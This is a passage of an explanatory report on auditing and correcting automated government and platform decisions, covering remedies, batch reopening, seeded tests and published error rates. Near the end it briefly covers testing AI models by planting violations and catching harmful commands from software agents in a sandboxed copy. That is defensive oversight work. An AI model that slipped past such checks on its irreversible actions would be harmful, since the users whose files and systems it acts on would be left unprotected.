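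Until then, the organisation should normally put things back as they were before the decision, though a platform can keep a possibly dangerous account suspended. HMRC resumed payments to eligible claimants and backdated them, but an agency that annuls a decision has to pay before it knows whether the claimant is eligible. It should tell the claimant at the start whether it might ask for the money back, because a family that fears a new debt may not dare to spend it on rent. A sensible rule is to recover interim payments only from people who gave false information.

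Arrears replace lost income but don't compensate for the hardship a family suffered without it. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. About one in 280 eligible claimants received compensation. HMRC cited the low total when auditors asked about claimants' experience, but the total may be low only because few people applied.

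A small automatic payment would reach the rest. At £25 each, paying 14,400 people would have cost about £360,000, and anybody with a larger loss could still have claimed more. The National Audit Office also found that HMRC could not calculate the average time families had waited for their money. If the automatic payment rose with each week of delay, an agency would have to record how long each person waited.

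### Reopening every decision made the same way

When a defect comes from a rule, a data source or a model version, other people probably have the same case. HMRC's late payroll check restored 5,327 payments without requiring each family to prove that it lived in the UK. An organisation can correct a batch of decisions in six steps:

1. Switch off the faulty rule or model.
2. List every decision it affected, including closed cases and those that nobody contested.
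3. Reverse at once any decision that the existing records show to be wrong.
4. Review a random sample of the others. If most are wrong, restore everyone's earlier position and then decide each case again. If few are wrong, have officers review them individually, starting with the people in greatest hardship.
5. Trace the consequences, such as debts, penalties and information sent to other agencies, and reverse those too.
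6. Write to everybody affected, and publish how many decisions the organisation reversed, upheld and has yet to review.

HMRC's enquiries in Northern Ireland would have been a good case for restoring everyone's payments first. Some residents had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border with Ireland, and the travel data did not record their return. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants there (90%) were eligible. Restoring all 826 payments would have cost about £10,000 to £16,000 a month in benefit for the 82 who were ineligible. HMRC learned the exact proportion only later, but it could have got a good idea of it from a random sample of 50 cases.

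Michigan reopened its decisions much later. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and impose penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not earned them, and it could treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency completed its own review of 62,784 findings in 2017.

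| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,000 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 10,000 |

If the agency had reopened only the fully automated cases, about 10,000 people would still have had a false finding of fraud against them. A batch should therefore include every decision that relied on the faulty rule, even if an employee approved it.

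By the time of the review, the state had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some of them had gone bankrupt. Repaying the money could not undo this harm. In 2022, nine years after MiDAS began, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Cancelling all the fully automated findings as soon as the fault emerged would have been quicker and fairer. These included about 6,000 that the review upheld, but the agency could have made those again after giving each person proper notice and a chance to reply.

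## A worked design for a benefits agency, and how to audit it

The agency in this example is fictional, and every figure in the first table is an assumption. The agency's software suspends benefit payments, and some of its mistakes cause severe harm, such as eviction.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Automated suspensions a year | 100,000 |
| Wrong suspensions | 8,000, including 500 that do severe harm |
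| Wronged people who appeal | 10% |
| Wronged people who win their appeal | 80% |
| Severe errors that the check flags | 80% |
| Other errors that the check flags | 20% |
| Sound suspensions that the check flags | 2% |
| Flagged errors that a reviewer recognises | 90% |
| Time to review a file | 30 minutes |

If appeals are the only correction channel, 800 wronged people appeal and 640 win, about 40 of them in severe cases. The other 7,360 errors go uncorrected, a miss rate of 92%.

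Under the decision rule set out earlier, any suspension that could do severe harm should get a full review. This agency often can't tell from the file which ones those are, and reviewing all 100,000 would take about 31 full-time reviewers. Assume that it can pay for two. It should let the software suspend fewer payments, but until then it can use a narrow check to decide which files get a full review:

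1. The software proposes a suspension and sends the claimant a notice listing the facts it relied on. The payment continues during the notice period.
2. A program tests every proposal against the agency's grounds. It flags the file if no regulation authorises the suspension, the claimant's details conflict with the wage record, nobody has read the claimant's reply, or the reasons cite facts that are not in the file. It also flags any case on the list of intolerable outcomes.
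3. An officer from outside the software team reads each flagged file and decides whether the suspension is right.
4. The officer cancels a wrong suspension, corrects a slip or lets a sound suspension go ahead. If the cause could affect other people, the agency searches for their cases too.
5. Unflagged suspensions take effect after the notice period, and every claimant keeps the right to appeal.

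The next table compares this check with reading the same number of files at random.

| | Suspensions | Flagged | Corrected through the check | Corrected through random reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 500 | 400 | 360 | 17 |
| Other errors | 7,500 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 252 |
| Sound suspensions | 92,000 | 1,840 | – | – |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,740 | 1,710 | 269 |

The reading takes 1,870 hours, a little more than one reviewer works in a year. It takes about five hours for each severe error corrected, compared with about 110 hours for random reading. Appeals could match the check's 360 corrections of severe errors only if 90% of the people with severe cases appealed.

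The check does much less for ordinary errors. If the remaining wronged people appeal and win at the same rates as before, about 5,800 of the 8,000 errors remain uncorrected after both stages. The miss rate falls to 26% for severe errors but only to 72% for all errors. The agency should publish both figures.

### When the advantage disappears

The check finds more of the severe errors than random reading does, as long as it flags a larger share of severe errors than of all files. Here it flags 80% of the severe errors and 3.7% of all files. In the next table the agency can still read only 3,740 files, so when the check flags more than that, officers read a random selection of the flagged files.

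| Severe errors flagged | False-alarm rate | Files flagged | Severe errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3,740 | 360 |
| 80% | 10% | 11,100 | 121 |
| 80% | 20% | 20,300 | 66 |
| 80% | 85% | 80,100 | 17 |
| 40% | 2% | 3,540 | 180 |
| 40% | 10% | 10,900 | 62 |
| 10% | 2% | 3,390 | 45 |
| 3.4% | 2% | 3,357 | 15 |

The check beats random reading until its false-alarm rate reaches about 85% or it flags just 3.4% of severe errors, but it becomes much less useful long before that. Raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% loses two-thirds of the severe corrections, because 92,000 of the suspensions are sound and false alarms on them soon fill the officers' time.

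An agency that tracked only its catch rate, the share of errors flagged, would not notice this loss. For this reason, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports its auditor's 30% catch rate only alongside the 16% false-alarm rate. At those rates, this agency's check would flag about 17,000 files, and only one in seven would contain an error.

### The files that nobody read

Auditors have to sample the 96,260 unflagged files to estimate how many errors they contain. As with unappealed denials, reading the 3,740 flagged files more carefully would not reveal that number. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that this holds for any check that selects files for review.

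In this example, the unflagged files contain 6,000 ordinary errors and 100 severe ones. A random audit of 1,000 would measure the ordinary errors well. It would find about 62, enough to estimate their rate to within 1.5 percentage points. But it would contain only one severe error on average, and the chance of finding none is

(1 − 100/96,260)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

Even if the agency found none, the check could have missed up to about 288 severe errors, by the sampling formula given earlier. Since officers corrected 360, the agency could claim only that its check flags at least 56% of severe errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning about rare cases. If 1% of all items matter and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items, the check may still be missing half of the ones that matter.

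To rule out 100 or more missed severe errors, auditors would have to read about 2,900 unflagged files and find no severe errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no audit method can do much better, even if it chooses each file based on what the previous one showed. Their guarantees hold only if the agency finalizes the check before opening the audit sample. If the agency then changes the check to catch the errors the audit found, it needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

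### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases avoid the problem of rarity because the agency chooses how many to plant. Suppose it plants 300 files with severe errors among the proposed suspensions, and the program flags 240 of them. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 84%. If the agency planted only 30 files and the program flagged 24, the interval would run from 63% to 90%.

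The 240 flagged seeds then go to officers along with the real files. If officers recognise 216 of them (90%), the two stages together catch 72%. The agency can use this figure to estimate how many real errors are left, a method that the programmer Harlan Mills developed for software in 1972. If officers corrected 360 real severe errors and the channel catches 72%, there were about 500 to begin with, and 140 remain. Allowing for chance in the seeds, the number remaining is probably between 110 and 180. This estimate is far more precise than the random audit, but it is only correct if the seeds are as hard to catch as real errors.

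The work takes 2,790 hours, which fits within the agency's budget of 3,200 hours for two reviewers. Preparing the seeds takes 300 hours, assuming an hour each, and officers spend another 120 reading the ones that reach them. The random audit takes 500 hours, and the flagged files take 1,870.

#### Keeping the seeds secret

Officers should not know which files are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests may inflate accuracy because analysts can behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center hides tests among its police evidence. A separate quality division, which reports to senior management, invents the suspects, prepares the samples and submits requests in the names of police officers who have agreed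 to this. By 2018 the target was for these tests to make up about 5% of each section's casework, close to the 6% of officers' files that would be seeds at the invented agency.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases and recognised 51 as tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". Analysts who correctly identify a test and explain how they knew receive a gift card, while those who guess wrong pay a dollar. The division uses their explanations to make better tests.

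All 901 results were satisfactory, but some of the standards were lenient. A fingerprint case could pass even if the analyst found no print, provided they had used the right technique. One test also exposed a fault outside the analysis, when a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. A benefits agency should likewise send seeds through the whole process, including the post room. Each seed needs an invented claimant and a marker that stops the payment system from acting on it.

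### Seeds that resemble real errors

People who plant errors to test a check tend to plant the kind it was built to find. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, tested this with spreadsheets. In an earlier study, the two best tools had scored 80% and 84% on planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko instead used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 mistakes of their own. Five people each ran two tools on them, which gave the tools 970 chances to flag an error usefully. They did so five times, or 0.5%. Students who inspected the same spreadsheets by eye found 56% of the errors.

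Most of the natural mistakes were planning errors, in which the student misunderstood the task and then correctly entered the wrong formula. Such errors leave little for software to detect. The gap may be smaller in practice, since these were students' spreadsheets and the study did not test the tools' mapping features. In a study of 50 business spreadsheets, about 80% of the errors found were credited to software, but nobody knows how many errors went undetected.

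The invented agency could make the same mistake. Staff might plant 300 files with mismatched claimant numbers, which the program finds easily, while many real errors come from a misread regulation. Suppose the check flags 80% of the seeds but only 40% of real severe errors, and officers correct 180 of the real errors. The agency would estimate from the seeds that 70 remained, when the true number was 320. The random audit offers a partial defence, because 1,000 unflagged files would now contain about three severe errors instead of one. If the audit keeps finding more errors than the seeds predict, the seeds are too easy to find.

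The best seeds are real wrong suspensions with the names and dates changed. The agency should take them from random audits as well as appeals, since appeals mainly reveal errors that claimants can recognise. The mix of seeds should match how often each type of severe error occurs. The US congressional watchdog GAO criticised one office of the airport security agency TSA for choosing covert tests largely by professional judgement instead of a risk assessment, which left limited assurance that it was testing for the most likely threats. The benefits agency also needs many different source cases. If its 300 seeds are all variations on ten old files, the true uncertainty range is much wider than 75% to 84%.

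Some test files with planted errors should contain two. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) asked two AI models to audit records of automated trading with planted violations. When a record contained a second defect, one model reported the original violation in 30% of cases, down from 93%, and the other in 32%, down from 78%. The agency should score each planted error separately. Either error would be enough to flag the file, but an officer who saw only a missing date in the notice might reissue it without correcting the wrong wages.

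### A real audit of denials

The US Department of Labor runs an audit of this kind, Denied Claims Accuracy, for unemployment benefits. Each state draws a random sample of its denials every week, aiming for at least 150 a year of each of three types. Investigators read the file and conduct new interviews, so they can find errors that the file doesn't show. The table gives national results for 2023 from *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke 2025), a guide for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The last three columns are shares of the wrong denials.

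| Reason for denial | Denials that were wrong | Agency had already resolved the error | Claimant received payment | State could not act, for example under its finality rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 11.3% | 13% | 66% | 17% |
| How the person left the job | 11.1% | 2% | 42% | 23% |
| Other rules, such as searching for work | 12.9% | 10% | 48% | 12% |

The states' ordinary channels had corrected few of these errors before the audit, though some appeals may still have been pending. In most of the cases missing from the last two columns, the claimant was ineligible for another reason or had stopped filing weekly claims after the denial. A notice should therefore tell people to keep filing weekly claims while they appeal.

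According to the audit, normal procedures could not have detected 45% of the wrong denials over past work or pay, for example because an employer had reported too little. A narrow check on the same records would probably miss them too.

Finality rules had an even greater effect in Georgia. They or similar rules are probably why the state could not correct about three-quarters of its wrong denials of this type. The sample had only 146 cases, but a designer should still check that the law lets an agency correct errors its audit finds after the appeal deadline.

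The Department of Labor's report format has features worth copying. It gives one rate for all wrong denials and another that excludes those already corrected, with a confidence interval for each. It separately counts denials that were right but cited the wrong reason. Footnotes disclose any weeks in which the state drew no sample. The state figures are imprecise, however. In the department's specimen report, the error rate is 11.6%, plus or minus about six points, based on 128 cases. According to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*, the state agencies also conduct the investigations themselves, so they are less independent than an outside auditor.

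The food assistance programme SNAP has a similar measure that is harder to interpret. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 44.5% of denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal year 2023 had some error. That figure combines wrong decisions (17%) with faults such as late or unclear notices. The next year's national rate was 43.8%, and state rates ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). These totals don't show how many of Georgia's errors were wrong decisions and how many were other faults, such as poor notices. The programme's headline payment error rate, which USDA (2026) put at 10.6% for fiscal year 2025, leaves out wrongful denials because it covers only households that received benefits.

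### What to publish

The invented agency could publish the following figures each year, broken down by software version and type of suspension.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of suspensions flagged | 3.7% of 100,000 |
| Flagged suspensions that officers cancelled | 1,710 of 3,740 (46%) |
| Seeded severe errors that the program flagged | 80% (75–84%) |
| Flagged seeds that officers recognised | 90% (86–93%) |
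| False-alarm rate | 2% |
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged files | 6.3% (5–8%) |
| Appeals and reversals, with suspensions that passed the check shown separately | Numbers and rates |
| Corrections under each ground, and their causes | Numbers |
| Time until the agency repaired each error, and errors it could not repair | Median, longest and number |

The agency should publish totals even if it has to withhold small local counts for privacy. In the US insurance marketplaces, patients took at least 5,881 denials to external review in 2024, or 4% of those that insurers had upheld. But KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* could not calculate how often those reviews upheld the insurer, because the data left out small values.

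Some results should prompt an investigation, although each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign of failure | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Officers never reverse a suspension | The flagged suspensions were all sound | See whether officers also approve the seeds |
| Officers approve nearly everything | The program raises too many false alarms | Have a second officer reread 50 approved files without seeing the result |
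| One ground accounts for nearly all corrections | One fault is causing most errors | Read 50 of the cases and see whether they have a common cause |
| An error returns after the agency has fixed it | A new fault has the same effect | Run the old wrong cases through the current software |

Officers in this example cancel 46% of flagged suspensions, so the chance that an officer would properly approve 20 typical suspensions in a row is about one in 200,000. A manager who saw such a run could reasonably ask whether the officer was reading the files. But setting a target for cancellations would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by cancelling sound suspensions.

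A catch-all category can hide the causes of errors even when an organisation publishes its reasons. Marketplace insurers gave "other" as the reason for 36% of the in-network claims they denied in 2024, according to Becker's *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates*. It was the most common reason, while lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5%. If an agency's officers often choose "other", the agency should read those files and either add a new ground or stop accepting "other" as a reason.

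### Platforms and software agents

A platform has to set a much lower false-alarm rate because it makes so many decisions. At 2%, the eight social media platforms discussed earlier would send about 25 million correct restrictions a year to reviewers. At two minutes per restriction, reviewing them would occupy some 525 people. A platform could limit the check to account bans or require stronger evidence before it flags a post. It should also replace its seeds often, as slang and rules change, and publish catch rates by language.

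For actions a software agent cannot undo, the catch rate matters more than the speed of repair. To measure it, the developer can plant harmful commands in a copy of the user's system, where they can't do damage. In the random audit, reviewers should sample actions from the log, including those the system allowed without a check. They should also ask some users whether the result was what they wanted, because a log can show that the agent deleted a folder, but often only the user knows whether the folder mattered.
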